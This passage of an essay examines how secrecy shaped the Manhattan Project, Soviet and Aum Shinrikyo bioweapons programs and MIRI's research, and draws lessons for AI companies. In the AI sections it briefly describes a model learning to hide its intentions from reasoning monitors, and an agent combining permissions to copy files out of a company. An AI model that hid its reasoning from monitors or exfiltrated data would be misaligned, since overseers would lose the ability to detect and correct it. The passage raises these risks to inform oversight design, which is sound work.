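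Oak Ridge then set up small groups to make their own calculations, and its engineers started redesigning the plant so that no single stuck valve could let uranium build up. When Feynman returned a few months later to check the blueprints, he couldn't tell whether one of the symbols was a valve or a window. Too embarrassed to ask, he pointed at one and said, "What happens if this valve gets stuck?" The engineers traced the pipes on the drawings and found a flaw. He says this was pure luck, but the engineers could recognize the flaw themselves only because they now knew what they were trying to prevent.

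### How far to trust Feynman's story

Feynman told this story to an audience about thirty years later, with himself as the hero, but some of it fits other evidence. Christy was well suited to the work on uranium solutions. *Canadian Contributions to the Manhattan Project and Early Nuclear Research* (2021) reports that he had predicted the critical mass of a small Los Alamos reactor that ran on dissolved uranium, and that measurements agreed closely with his figure.

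Other evidence suggests that Oak Ridge knew more about the hazard than Feynman implies. Dixon Callihan, who later ran Oak Ridge's experiments on critical masses, wrote that he was "confident" that the designers of K-25, another plant there, had recognized the hazard early and allowed for it as far as they could. He cited no document to support this (Callihan (1985), *Comments on the "Weinberg" Issue*). He and Feynman could both be right, because K-25 separated uranium as a gas, while Feynman was describing a plant that purified it in solution. K-25's formal safety study began only in 1945.

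Feynman's claim that the plant would have blown up is an exaggeration. A solution that goes critical usually gives off a burst of radiation, heats up, bubbles and shuts itself down. The burst can kill people nearby but doesn't destroy the building. This happened at Y-12 in June 1958, when enriched uranium solution ran into a drum that workers thought was collecting water. Eight men received significant doses, and all survived the immediate effects.

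So the hazard was real, and compartmentalization had kept the people handling the material from seeing it. It is much less certain that only Segrè could have caught it, since someone else might have asked the same question before the plant held enough purified uranium to be dangerous.

### Knowing the danger was not enough

Los Alamos had four criticality accidents between July 1945 and May 1946, two of them fatal, even though people there understood the physics. *Lessons Learned from Early Criticality Accidents* (Malenfant, 1996) reprints an eyewitness report of the last one. The physicist Louis Slotin was lowering a beryllium shell by hand over a plutonium core to demonstrate the procedure to a colleague, who had asked to see it that afternoon. Slotin had said he would do it "in about two minutes". Raemer Schreiber, who was working in the same room, joked that in that case he would leave,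 but that he would stay if Slotin took half an hour. Everyone trusted Slotin's judgment. The core went critical, and Slotin later died.

In his report, Schreiber defended Slotin partly by arguing that the observers had agreed to the procedure by staying silent. Their silence was a poor check, since most of them were busy with something else. Malenfant's recommendations include an independent review of every such experiment by someone with experience of similar work, and a halt whenever the operators disagree.

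Oak Ridge started out knowing less but ended up with the safer method. Callihan had learned the hand method from Slotin only weeks before the accident. He went on to build an experimental facility at Oak Ridge with its controls in a separate, shielded area, according to the Y-12 National Security Complex's *Oak Ridge Critical Experiment Facility (Building 9213)*.

### What happened when the computing group learned the purpose

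Feynman's other story is about speed. Los Alamos simulated implosions on IBM punched-card accounting machines. Each pass of a deck of cards through the machines advanced the simulation by one small time step. The operators were mostly soldiers with technical training, and nobody had told them what the numbers meant.

Secrecy caused problems from the day the IBM machines arrived in April 1944. Los Alamos would not tell IBM where the machines were going, so the company could not send anyone to install them. Feynman and two colleagues assembled most of them from wiring diagrams. IBM named its best drafted repairman, and the Army assigned him to Los Alamos, but he arrived a few days after the machines, according to Archer (2021), in *The Los Alamos Computing Facility during the Manhattan Project*.

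When Feynman took over in early 1945, the work was going very slowly. He got permission through Oppenheimer to give the operators a lecture on what they were doing and why. He describes the result as a "complete transformation." The operators worked nights without supervision and invented better methods. Two later histories also report an improvement, though a smaller one.

| Account | Before | After | Improvement |
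|---|---|---|---|
| Feynman | 3 problems in nine months | 9 problems in three months | ninefold |
| Archer | less than one a month | 12 problems in four months | more than threefold |
| Lewis | three months per problem | about three weeks per problem | about fourfold |

The last row comes from *Trinity by the Numbers* (Lewis, 2021). In all three accounts the work got much faster, but the lecture was not the only change. In November 1944 the group began using new machines that could multiply three numbers at once or divide, which eliminated many manual steps. Feynman had replaced Stanley Frankel, who was more interested in clever tricks with the machines than in supervising people and reportedly got on badly with the soldiers. The operators also had almost a year's practice by then, and the approaching test gave them a deadline.

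The new machines had been running for about four months before the speedup, if Archer is right that the lecture was in March 1945. But Archer infers that date partly from the fact that the group finished nothing that month. Starting the comparison from the worst month makes any improvement look bigger. According to Lewis, a second group did calculations by hand and never learned the purpose, but neither history gives the output figures needed for a fair comparison.

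The largest single gain came from running two or three problems at the same time, with cards of different colors, so that no machine sat idle. Someone could in principle have thought of that without knowing about the bomb. Catching errors depended more on understanding. An operator who knows that a higher pressure means a bigger explosion can notice when a pressure looks silly. Shortly before the test, the operators worked out that a wrong number on one card would at first spoil only the cards near it, then a few more on each pass. So they ran a small deck of about ten cards around the mistake instead of rerunning all fifty, caught up with the main deck and swapped in the corrected cards.

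The lecture probably accounts for a fair share of the improvement, though not for a ninefold one. At the Los Alamos rate of spying, telling about twenty operators five months before Hiroshima added only about 0.4% to the chance of a leak.

### Two calculations that few people could check

In the summer of 1942, Edward Teller, one of the physicists studying bomb designs with Oppenheimer in Berkeley, suggested that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing energy that could heat the surrounding air enough to spread the reaction around the world. The reaction would spread only if the burning air gained energy from fusion faster than it lost it.

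Oppenheimer took the worry to his superior, Arthur Compton, who later recalled thinking that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than run such a risk. Hans Bethe and others in the group checked the calculations and found that Teller had made very pessimistic assumptions. With realistic ones, the reaction would die out. Teller accepted this, and every nuclear test since has confirmed it.

The few people who checked the calculation also wanted to build the bomb, and Ord points out that a typical academic paper gets more outside review than it did. He adds that the Germans had a similar worry about a fission reaction running out of control. According to Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, Werner Heisenberg never gave him a final answer on whether it could. Keeping the American result secret made sense only because it was reassuring. If Teller's fear had been justified, the Americans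 would have needed to warn the Germans, who could have destroyed the world just as easily.

The other calculation was for Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll on March 1, 1954. The bomb had a yield of about 15 megatons of TNT. Ord gives the prediction as 5 megatons, and other accounts say 6.

The fuel contained two forms of lithium. The Los Alamos scientists expected lithium-6 to contribute to the explosion and assumed lithium-7 would do almost nothing. But when a very fast neutron hits lithium-7, it can split the nucleus and release tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The lithium-7 contributed more energy than the lithium-6. Fallout spread much farther than planned and reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

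Weapons scientists with clearances had made this prediction and had spent much longer on it than the Berkeley group had spent on the atmosphere. Ord therefore doubts that anyone should have been more than 99% confident in the 1942 result. The warning seems fair, but the comparison is somewhat imperfect. Castle Bravo is famous because the prediction was so wrong, and nobody has counted the secret calculations that turned out to be right. The 1942 group was also specifically looking for ways the world might end, whereas the Bravo team was trying to predict the bomb's yield.

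Openness would probably have led to the same answer about whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, with better grounds for believing it. It had a real chance of changing the answer for Castle Bravo, because the mistake was a single assumption about an ordinary nucleus, which a physicist outside the weapons program could have questioned or tested. But publishing that assumption would have revealed the bomb's fuel, so full openness wasn't realistic.

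Ord suggests two remedies that would have kept the secret: a red team, whose job is to make the strongest case against going ahead, and a separate team that does the analysis from scratch. The second team is useful only if it thinks differently from the first. If one team misses one in five dangerous errors, adding an equally good, independent team would cut that to one in twenty-five. But if half of the first team's misses come from an assumption that both teams share, the two teams together would still miss about one in nine. Two teams that had both learned that lithium-7 does nothing would have made the same mistake.

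### What safety staff at an AI company need to know

Some AI companies already divide their research this way. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had developed its o1 model under "information tenting", which required staff to check that a colleague was cleared to know about the project before discussing it in shared parts of the office. There seems to be no public evidence on whether this practice has hidden a hazard from anyone, and a company would have little reason to disclose it if it had.

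The Army's mistake at Oak Ridge is easy to repeat with an AI model. The Army had a safe limit that was correct for metal, but people then put the material in water. Similarly, a safety team might test a model and conclude that it can't do much harm on its own. If another team later gives the model internet access, or lets it change the code that trains its successor, that conclusion may no longer apply. As with the boxes on either side of the wall, two teams may also each give an agent permissions that are harmless alone but together let it copy files and send them out of the company.

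Safety staff therefore need to know where every copy of a model is running, what it can reach and what it can do at its best. They also need advance notice of changes and access to records of past incidents, including embarrassing ones from other teams.

They can do most of this without learning how to train the model, just as Feynman could check the boxes without knowing how Oak Ridge separated uranium. They can also test a model without being able to copy its weights. But some algorithmic secrets are relevant to safety. For example, a safety team may watch for bad behavior by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. If the training team has started rewarding reasoning that looks harmless, the model may learn to hide its intentions, and the safety team can no longer rely on this check. The safety team therefore has to know what the training rewards, even if it never sees the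 rest of the method.

Everyone else should at least know what their work is for and what could go wrong with it. A contractor who grades a model's answers about viruses can spot a worrying one much more easily if someone has explained what the worry is.

### Who may cross compartments, and how a warning gets through

The Apollo Research report on internal deployment recommends basing each employee's access on their task. That rule would have kept Segrè out of Oak Ridge. His task was to fix the assays, and he noticed the green water on the way. A company should let a few people enter any compartment without having to say what they expect to find. They should have enough technical skill to recognize a problem, and their pay shouldn't depend on the project going ahead.

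At least two people should be able to see everything, in case one falls ill. At the Los Alamos leak rate, adding two people to a group of thirty for three years would raise the risk of a leak by about 0.3 percentage points. That probably understates the risk, since anyone who can see everything is an obvious target for a spy. The company can reduce the risk by letting them inspect material only where it is kept, without taking copies away.

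An employee who notices a hazard often won't know whom it affects, because compartments hide that too. The company needs someone who knows about all the secret projects and can pass the warning on. A single recipient might fail to do so, as Lyman Briggs did, so warnings should go to two people who don't report to each other and aren't in charge of the project concerned. If the flaw is one of Kantrowitz's cherished errors, the project's leader has the most reason to suppress the warning.

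The warning should include what is dangerous, under what conditions, and why. Security staff will want to remove the reason, as the colonel did, and sometimes they will be right. But a rule without a reason covers only the situations its author thought of. Someone with authority over both compartments should be available to settle the matter quickly, and the risky activity should stop until they do. Oppenheimer's sentence worked because it left the colonel responsible if he refused.

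The Army first treated the alarm as proof that people had been told too much, and security staff also have to avoid that reaction. Employees who see a colleague get into trouble for asking about another team's work will stop asking. A company can test its system by planting a harmless fault in one compartment and timing how long the warning takes to reach the affected team.

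## What secrecy cost covert biological weapons programs

Los Alamos could let its scientists talk freely because they all worked behind one fence and most of them knew what they were building. Secrecy is harder for a program that breaks a treaty, because it has to hide the purpose of its laboratories from nearly everyone, including many of the people who work in them. The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1972, bans developing and possessing germ weapons. The convention has no inspectors, but any member that kept working on such weapons had to deny the work existed.

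### Skills that spread by contact

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefense at George Mason University, argues in her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that this kind of secrecy damages the work itself. She thinks the hard part of making a biological weapon is acquiring tacit knowledge, and work with living organisms needs a lot of it because they behave unpredictably. She considers the right materials, equipment and scientific papers the easy part, though many officials assume they are all a state or terrorist group needs.

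Passing on tacit knowledge can take years of close contact. A large project also produces knowledge that no single team member holds completely, so a newcomer can't get it by reading the files or hiring one expert. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a set of book reviews with the author's reply, gives the example of a flu experiment that alarmed security officials. A large team working in one place spent ten years preparing the experiment and four years doing it, and the published article was eight pages long.

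The knowledge also fades if nobody uses it. By the early 2000s, the United States had lost so many nuclear weapons specialists to retirement that it struggled to remake a foam it had once produced for Trident missile warheads.

Covert programs restrict the contact that their work depends on. They scatter their sites, stop people at different sites from talking to each other, and often choose staff for loyalty. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes that the Soviet authorities avoided links between parts of their program so that nobody would know too much. This caused repeated trouble when a laboratory handed its work over for production. Harsh punishment made things worse, and in three of the programs she studied, staff faked results because they were afraid to report failure.

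She interviewed former weapons scientists in the United States, Russia and Kazakhstan between 2008 and 2012, and compared five programs. The costs and verdicts in the table are hers.

| Program | Length | Cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | about 60 years | about $35 billion | Working weapons, but not the new generation it wanted |
| United States | 27 years | about $700 million | A small arsenal that disappointed the military |
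| Iraq | 20 years | over $80 million in the last five years | No effective weapon |
| South Africa | 12 years | over $30 million | Poisons for assassination only |
| Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult | 6 years | about $10 million | Failure at every stage |

Scientists whose projects failed may prefer to blame the organization, which makes interviews like these less reliable. But she found similar complaints in very different countries, so this bias is less likely to explain all of them.

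### Other reasons the programs failed

The American biological weapons program was a disappointment even though it never had to hide from treaty partners, having ended before the Biological Weapons Convention existed. This makes it harder to blame secrecy for the failures of covert programs. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes the American program's poor results to divided management. About a dozen agencies had a say in it, and it had nobody like Leslie Groves of the Manhattan Project to defend its budget.

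Jacques Hymans, a political scientist who studies why nuclear weapons programs fail, asks how the Soviets accomplished anything if their program was as badly organized as she says. He suggests that its size and fragmentation may have helped by letting scientists avoid Moscow's attention, whereas scientists in Iraq's much smaller program could not avoid Saddam Hussein's.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that Soviet scientists were far from free, because the KGB (the Soviet security service), the Communist Party and the official trade unions had people in every facility. She credits the program's improvements to a few facility directors and politicians who found ways around the system. Those improvements didn't spread because the program was so compartmentalized.

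She also uses South Africa to show that scientists don't always do good work when left alone. The country's politicians and generals left the program to its director, Wouter Basson, who used his freedom to enrich himself. Hymans points out that the program did succeed at its main assigned task, supplying poisons to death squads. Secrecy kept out both meddling officials and anyone who might have checked the accounts.

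Central planning is harder to rule out as the real cause. Soviet factories ran short of parts and inflated their figures even in industries that weren't secret. Stalin also backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, and Soviet biology lost many of its best people as a result. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks secrecy, political interference and economic problems did more damage together than they would have separately. That is plausible, but it means we can't tell from her cases how much damage secrecy did by itself.

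Her best evidence is about timing. By the 1960s the Soviet program had achieved about as much as the American one, despite a twenty-year head start. In its last two decades, when it was illegal, it grew enormously but failed to produce the genetically engineered weapons that were its main goal. That goal had also become much harder, though, so this comparison isn't clean either. The Soviet atomic bomb project was also secret and centrally planned, yet it succeeded in 1949, helped by stolen designs and by Lysenko mostly leaving physics alone.

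Secrecy probably made these programs worse, but nobody can say by how much. Alexander Montgomery, another reviewer, wondered how the Soviet program "ever produced anything useful at all" given its list of problems. The program had so many problems at once that it is weak evidence about the effect of any one of them.

### Biopreparat and the defector

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and expanded its biological weapons program at about the same time. The largest part of the expansion was Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian network of institutes and factories. Ken Alibek, its former first deputy director, said it had more than 30,000 staff.

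Foreigners had suspected the Soviet Union of working on germ weapons long before that. In 1938 the defense commissar, Kliment Voroshilov, said in a speech that the country was "fully prepared" to use poison gas and bacteria against an aggressor that used them first. His colleagues considered this a gross indiscretion. During the Second World War, German intelligence officers learned more by questioning Soviet prisoners. Two of these officers passed the information, some of which was wrong, to the Americans in 1945.

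An anthrax outbreak near a Soviet military laboratory in 1979 gave Western governments a much stronger reason to suspect that the Soviet Union was breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, but they still had little idea how large the program was.

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's institutes, described the program after he defected to Britain in 1989. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) dates his defection to late October, while *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates it to March. October fits better with the internal papers, which show Soviet officials still working out their story in December. Alibek moved to the United States in 1992 and described more of the program, though other specialists dispute some of his claims.

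The program hid its scale from foreign governments better than the Manhattan Project had. The secrecy lasted about fifteen years, with tens of thousands of employees in a country that could stop them from leaving, until one well-placed person got out.

Compartments did limit what Pasechnik and later witnesses could reveal. According to Zilinskas, even Biopreparat's managers weren't cleared to know about top-level decisions, though they learned of some from military scientists who talked too freely when relaxed. Pasechnik never read the memorandum he believed had helped start the expansion, and knew its contents only from friends. As of 2016, the government documents from the period were still classified, and none of the military officers who ran the program had spoken about it except to deny it.

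### A false belief that nobody could check

President Nixon ended the American germ weapons program in November 1969, and American and foreign reporters watched the disposal of its stocks. Yet Zilinskas and his co-author found that every former Soviet weapons scientist they interviewed had attended KGB briefings at which officers said that the American program was continuing and that the Soviet Union therefore had to have one too.

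Some scientists found these briefings crude, but they had no good way to check them. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the Americans had stopped, but didn't necessarily tell the people below them. Soviet military intelligence often exaggerated American strength, which helped win money for weapons.

Visits to the American sites didn't always convince Soviet officials that the weapons program had ended. A Soviet delegation visited former weapons buildings in August 1972, as the Americans were turning them into cancer laboratories, but its leader complained that the visit was superficial. Alibek had helped run Biopreparat for years by December 1991, when he toured the American sites himself and found no weapons program. By his own account, he had believed until then that the Americans were cheating.

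Yuri Ovchinnikov, a powerful biochemist who advised the Soviet leadership, had a different reason for wanting the program. He worried that Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West's. Several former weapons scientists told Zilinskas and his co-author that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in weapons and used them to get money and influence. He supposedly said that the Party would never pay for ten new drugs, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support." The quotation may be apocryphal.

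The belief that the Americans were cheating was a cherished error in Kantrowitz's sense, because institutes and careers depended on it. It was also a much bigger mistake than any a badly run laboratory could make, because it was an argument for having the program at all. An AI company could easily make a similar mistake. People who want to start a secret project will often say that a rival is already doing the same thing, and the evidence for this may be secret too. Someone who gains nothing from the project should check that claim before the company acts on it, and again every year or so.

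### The accident at Sverdlovsk

An anthrax outbreak that began in April 1979 killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a large industrial city now called Yekaterinburg. The spores had escaped from a military laboratory in the city, just upwind of the neighborhood where most victims lived or worked.

The best-known account of how it happened is in Alibek's memoir *Biohazard* (1999). A worker removed a clogged safety filter at the end of a shift and left a note that it needed replacing. His supervisor forgot to copy the note into the logbook, so the next shift checked the logbook, saw nothing about the filter, and started the equipment. Alibek heard this second-hand, so the details may be wrong.

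Soviet officials blamed tainted meat for the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. The KGB took away hospital records, which left doctors and families with little evidence to dispute that explanation, but two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, quietly kept tissue samples and notes from the autopsies. Within a year, émigré newspapers in the West printed reports of an accident, and the American government accused the Soviet Union of hiding one. But in 1988 Soviet health officials presented the meat explanation at meetings in the United States, and several American scientists found it plausible.

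Internal papers that Hoffman obtained show that some officials tried to be slightly more honest. In December 1989, after Pasechnik's defection, senior officials discussed the outbreak and decided to keep blaming natural causes, although they hinted in their own memo at a link to the military compound. On January 5, 1990, the Foreign Ministry sent 15 people a draft resolution that proposed telling the West that the accident was under investigation and exchanging some information with the Americans.

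The defense minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected five days later. He wrote that there had been no accident at the compound, and that an exchange would contradict all the Soviet Union's statements that it had never had biological weapons. The next day a deputy foreign minister withdrew the passage, calling it "unfortunate ambiguous wording". Two Party officials complained that he had "no right to disclose" such information in the draft.

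Yazov's second objection gets stronger with time because each denial makes a later admission more embarrassing. Officials who might have admitted to an accident in 1979 would, by 1990, also have had to admit to eleven years of lying.

The lying also reached the top of the Soviet government. In May 1990 the British and American ambassadors protested jointly about the weapons program. Mikhail Gorbachev asked for an explanation, and the Politburo member in charge of the arms industry sent him a very selective account. It isn't clear how much Gorbachev already knew, but if he had wanted to stop the program, he would have depended on the people hiding it for his facts. The head of an AI company who asks a secret team about an incident could be in the same position.

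Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, admitted that the military had caused it only in May 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Abramova and Grinberg published their autopsy findings in 1993. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory in early April 1979. Foreign governments had guessed the cause within about a year, but the victims' families waited thirteen years for their own government to admit it. Under Vladimir Putin, officials went back to saying that the Soviet program had been purely defensive.

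Hymans notes that the accident might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had been blowing toward the town. He finds this hard to reconcile with a book about how difficult biological weapons are to make. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers that the accident involved an unfinished product, and that an agent alone isn't a weapon. This is a fair reply about weapons, but it doesn't address the danger to people living near the laboratory. A secret project can endanger people who have never heard of it even when it is years from its goal.

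### Aum Shinrikyo's inner circle

Aum Shinrikyo began in the 1980s as a yoga school in Tokyo and turned into a cult whose founder, Shoko Asahara, wanted to hasten the end of the world. In March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people. By then the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan. Bleek writes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that only about a dozen of them personally carried out the crimes. Others helped staff the weapons buildings, often without knowing what they were doing.

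Aum Shinrikyo's weapons program was run by a small group inside a large organization, and outsiders know an unusual amount about it. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues interviewed former leaders, including some on death row, for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012). They found that the leaders did most of the important weapons work themselves. This made the secret easy to keep but severely limited the skills the program could use. The cult also preferred to do things internally, partly for secrecy, even when outside help would have been more efficient.

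Aum Shinrikyo's biological program failed completely. Its head had trained in the wrong branch of microbiology, and nobody else in the circle knew enough to compensate. One member fell into a vat of what was supposed to be a deadly toxin, nearly drowned, and showed no sign of poisoning. The group still kept returning to the program. According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), leaders often exaggerated their progress to please Asahara, so he was making decisions with some of the least reliable information in the group.

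The chemical program had the same founder and similar secrecy, but it produced a weapon that killed people. One of the dozen happened to have a master's degree in chemistry. Danzig also thinks that biological work depends more on hands-on experience, which fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument. Keeping the circle small made the result depend heavily on what a few people had studied at university, though it didn't guarantee failure.

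Asahara isolated or killed people who disagreed with him. In early 1989 the leaders strangled a member who wanted to leave, because he knew they had covered up an accidental death. Later that year several of them murdered a lawyer who was investigating the cult, along with his wife and one-year-old son. When one of the killers, a doctor, became distressed, Asahara had him shut in a tiny cell for a month with videos of sermons playing around the clock.

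One of the men who took part in the 1989 strangling said at his trial that Asahara always assigned a crime to several people at once. Each watched the others and assumed that someone else would object if something was really wrong. Members of any committee could make the same assumption, without threats or violence.

Even so, one member of the inner circle, who had helped kill the lawyer, ran off in 1990 with $1.5 million of the cult's money and then bargained with Asahara to keep some of it in return for his silence.

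### How lax policing helped

Aum's secret lasted partly because the police hardly tried to uncover it. They were reluctant to investigate a religious organization, and the cult had gained legal recognition as one in August 1989. Relatives of the murdered lawyer found an Aum badge in his home. The police visited the cult 16 days after the murders, when Asahara and several of the killers had already gone to Germany. In 1993 neighbors complained about a foul smell from one of the cult's buildings. The police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

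This makes Aum weak evidence that a dozen people can keep a secret from anyone seriously looking for it. But the case may also lead us to underestimate how well small groups keep secrets, because a similar group that gave up before attacking anyone would probably have stayed unknown.

The few times the police did act, they disrupted the weapons work without meaning to. In the fall of 1990 they arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, unaware that the cult was building a weapons plant there. The leaders thought a raid was coming and dismantled their facilities. When Danzig presented the findings, he said that "paranoia is an important disruptive factor".

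The interviews have limits. Prison visits lasted an hour at most, the prison allowed no recordings, and the head of the biological program wouldn't talk. The former leaders were also recalling events about twenty years earlier. Bleek worked on the early stages of the same research, so his account is only partly independent. But Danzig and colleagues acknowledge these problems, and the basic finding about who did the work doesn't depend on one person's memory.

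### What carries over to AI

Some obstacles that slowed these programs would hardly slow a secret AI project. Aum lost practical know-how when it moved its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security reasons. An AI team that moves can take exact copies of its code and weights, so it doesn't have to relearn how to make its current model. But it still needs its tacit knowledge to train the next one.

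AI systems can also supply skills that a small group lacks. Aum's leaders couldn't get an expert's help without telling the expert something. A team of ten that needs advice on statistics or chip design can get it from a model running on its own computers, without telling anyone outside the team. Lynn Eden, who introduced the reviews of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, asked in 2016 whether its argument would still hold once new laboratory tools made some skills less necessary. The same question now applies to the many more skills that AI can supply.

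Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that in biology even a good tool needs a user who can tell when it has gone wrong. That seems true of AI advice too, at least when the subject is new to everyone in the group. An AI model also has only the information the team gives it, so its advice can't account for facts held in another compartment. If the team is trying to decide whether that model is safe, asking it for a second opinion is a weak check.

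Secrecy will probably harm a team's ability to judge whether a powerful model is safe more than its ability to build one. A programmer usually finds out quickly whether code runs, and a team can measure a model's skills with existing tests. Safety is much harder to measure, because a model may pass every test and then behave badly in a situation that nobody thought to try. The team needs people with different experience to think of those situations, and a small closed group has few such people.

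The covert biological programs were bad at nearly everything, which gave the rest of the world some protection. A secret AI project might build its system well but fail to notice what was wrong with it. That would be more dangerous, and secrecy might not slow the project down.

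## What secrecy has done to AI research groups

Evidence from the covert weapons programs probably exaggerates how secrecy would affect an AI company, because nobody there expects to be shot for reporting a failure. Several AI research groups have chosen secrecy though they faced no threats and had no treaty to evade, and some of their members have since written about how it affected the work.

### A nonprofit stops publishing

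The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that worries about smarter-than-human AI escaping human control. In November 2018 it made its research "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay internal unless someone decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. According to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, MIRI was the first prominent group to stop openly publishing all its findings. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the policy was useful if only because it would generate data on its consequences.

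Soares (2018), writing as MIRI's executive director, worried that an insight into making AI safe might also make it more capable. He contrasted interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds so that rounding errors can't grow unnoticed. It makes a computer's answers more trustworthy but no faster, so its inventor could safely publish it. Probability theory can't recognize a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to developing programs that can. MIRI couldn't tell in advance which kind of insight it would find, so it wanted to wait before publishing.

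He also thought that openness was making his researchers censor themselves. They avoided ideas whose dangers they hadn't yet thought through, including many promising ones. At closed retreats, where they knew the discussions would stay private, they reported thinking more freely. The new policy let them tell colleagues first and decide about publication later. This was close to Oppenheimer's arrangement at Los Alamos, where scientists could talk freely within the group but not to outsiders. But the only evidence of a benefit was that people felt freer, which doesn't show that they produced better work.

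Finally, explaining half-finished ideas to outsiders took time, and Soares thought few outsiders had any use for them. He expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks, including trouble with hiring and fundraising and less feedback from other scientists. Still, he predicted that it would significantly speed up the research overall.

### What outsiders objected to

Donors could not tell from outside whether a group had exciting secrets, nothing worth publishing, or something to hide. Soares, for example, mentioned that he had solved the original version of a known problem about when an AI system can trust a modified version of itself. He said the paper would be out soon, "Or, at least, eventually," and donors had to take his word for the result until then.

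Published work had helped MIRI raise money before. Open Philanthropy, a large funder, had serious doubts about MIRI's research but gave it much more money after an outside expert praised a 2016 paper on assigning probabilities to mathematical statements.

MIRI continued to receive funding after it stopped publishing most of its work. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) lists about $6.4 million in contributions that year, more than two-thirds of it from Open Philanthropy. That answers the practical worry that secrecy would end funding, but not the objection that most donors couldn't judge what they were paying for.

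Critics also worried that a talented, isolated team could spend years on something pointless. MIRI's defenders replied that it hadn't received much useful criticism when its research was open. Only a few outsiders had engaged with the research, and they mostly said they didn't see why it would work. One defender quoted the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who thought working alone from 1945 to 1948 had taught him to trust his own judgment. But Grothendieck was isolated rather than secretive, and he later published an enormous amount.

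The comments under *On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger, 2018) give some idea of what MIRI stood to lose through secrecy. One reader pointed out that MIRI used "optimization" both for finding the highest or lowest value of a function, as mathematicians do, and for an agent changing the world to suit its preferences, which may be quite a different activity. MIRI may have had a good answer, but the reader could raise the point only because MIRI had published that part of its thinking.

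A student planning a dissertation on related problems feared duplicating work that MIRI had done in secret. Another commenter noted that the people MIRI hoped to hire in five years would be learning the subject from its publications, so secrecy would give them less to learn from.

### MIRI's own verdict

In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope left to make it their main work. MIRI repeated the verdict in a later strategy update. Without mentioning secrecy, Soares suggested three possible causes: MIRI had carried out the project badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong.

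Blaming secrecy for the whole failure would be unfair. MIRI was trying to find new foundations for AI that didn't depend on the training methods behind today's models. This was unlikely to succeed, and groups that publish freely haven't found a reliable way to make very powerful AI safe either. Nobody did the same research in public, so there is nothing to compare it with. MIRI published some other work in 2020, but warned that it was unrepresentative.

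Soares's prediction about speed held up badly, however. He and Yudkowsky lost hope partly because the work was moving too slowly, given how soon they thought dangerous AI might arrive. The research might have gone even more slowly in public. But outside readers can often find flaws in a theory or in how a team is pursuing it, and those were two of his three explanations for the failure. Even if secrecy didn't cause the failure, it may have made MIRI slower to discover that the project wasn't working.

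Secrecy also kept others from learning much from the failure. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* complains that in some research areas nobody really knows what MIRI tried or how it turned out. Another group could spend three years on the same dead end.

### One conversation with an outsider

*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) gives a more detailed account of a later MIRI team, which Kwa worked on from September 2022 to September 2023. The team started with three people and later doubled. Soares advised it for about one week in six. It was trying to understand how an idealized goal-seeking mind would work, but it mostly dropped the problems it took up because they proved too hard or irrelevant.

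Soares kept most of his detailed ideas from the team because he thought they might help people build more capable AI. He also doubted that sharing them would help enough, since the team was unlikely to succeed anyway. Kwa thought it more likely than not that full access would have made the project more successful.

The rules on sharing with outsiders were even harder to follow. The team could share its own ideas at its discretion but needed Soares's approval to share his. Since the point was to absorb his way of thinking, nobody could easily say whose idea was whose. Before sharing anything, the team would have needed a long discussion about which ideas it had come from, which discouraged people from sharing at all.

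Kwa concluded that the team had been too cautious. It feared that its way of thinking would spread to other safety researchers and from them to OpenAI, where it would speed up the development of more powerful models. Kwa thought there was too little evidence for this. He also pointed out that the team was stuck, so it probably didn't have many dangerous secrets, and that it could have worked openly until it began to get impressive results.

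When the team finally talked to Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher who had once worked at MIRI, he found so many problems that Kwa said he would have left the project sooner if he had known about them. An earlier conversation could have saved several people months of work. At the Los Alamos rate of spying, letting in one adviser for the whole year would have added about 0.05% to the chance of a leak, or 0.5% at ten times that rate.

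This is one member's account, and Kwa put much of the blame on the team's inexperience, Soares's unusual methods and difficulty communicating with him. But the role of secrecy is clearer in the lost criticism than in the failure of the earlier research, because Kwa could say what the outsider told him and what he would have done about it.

Kwa and one of his interviewers had also heard complaints from former MIRI employees about having to build one piece of a project without knowing what it was for. These complaints are second-hand, but if they are accurate, MIRI was withholding some information from its own staff, as Groves did, as well as from outsiders, as Oppenheimer did. It would then have lost part of the free internal discussion that was supposed to justify the policy.

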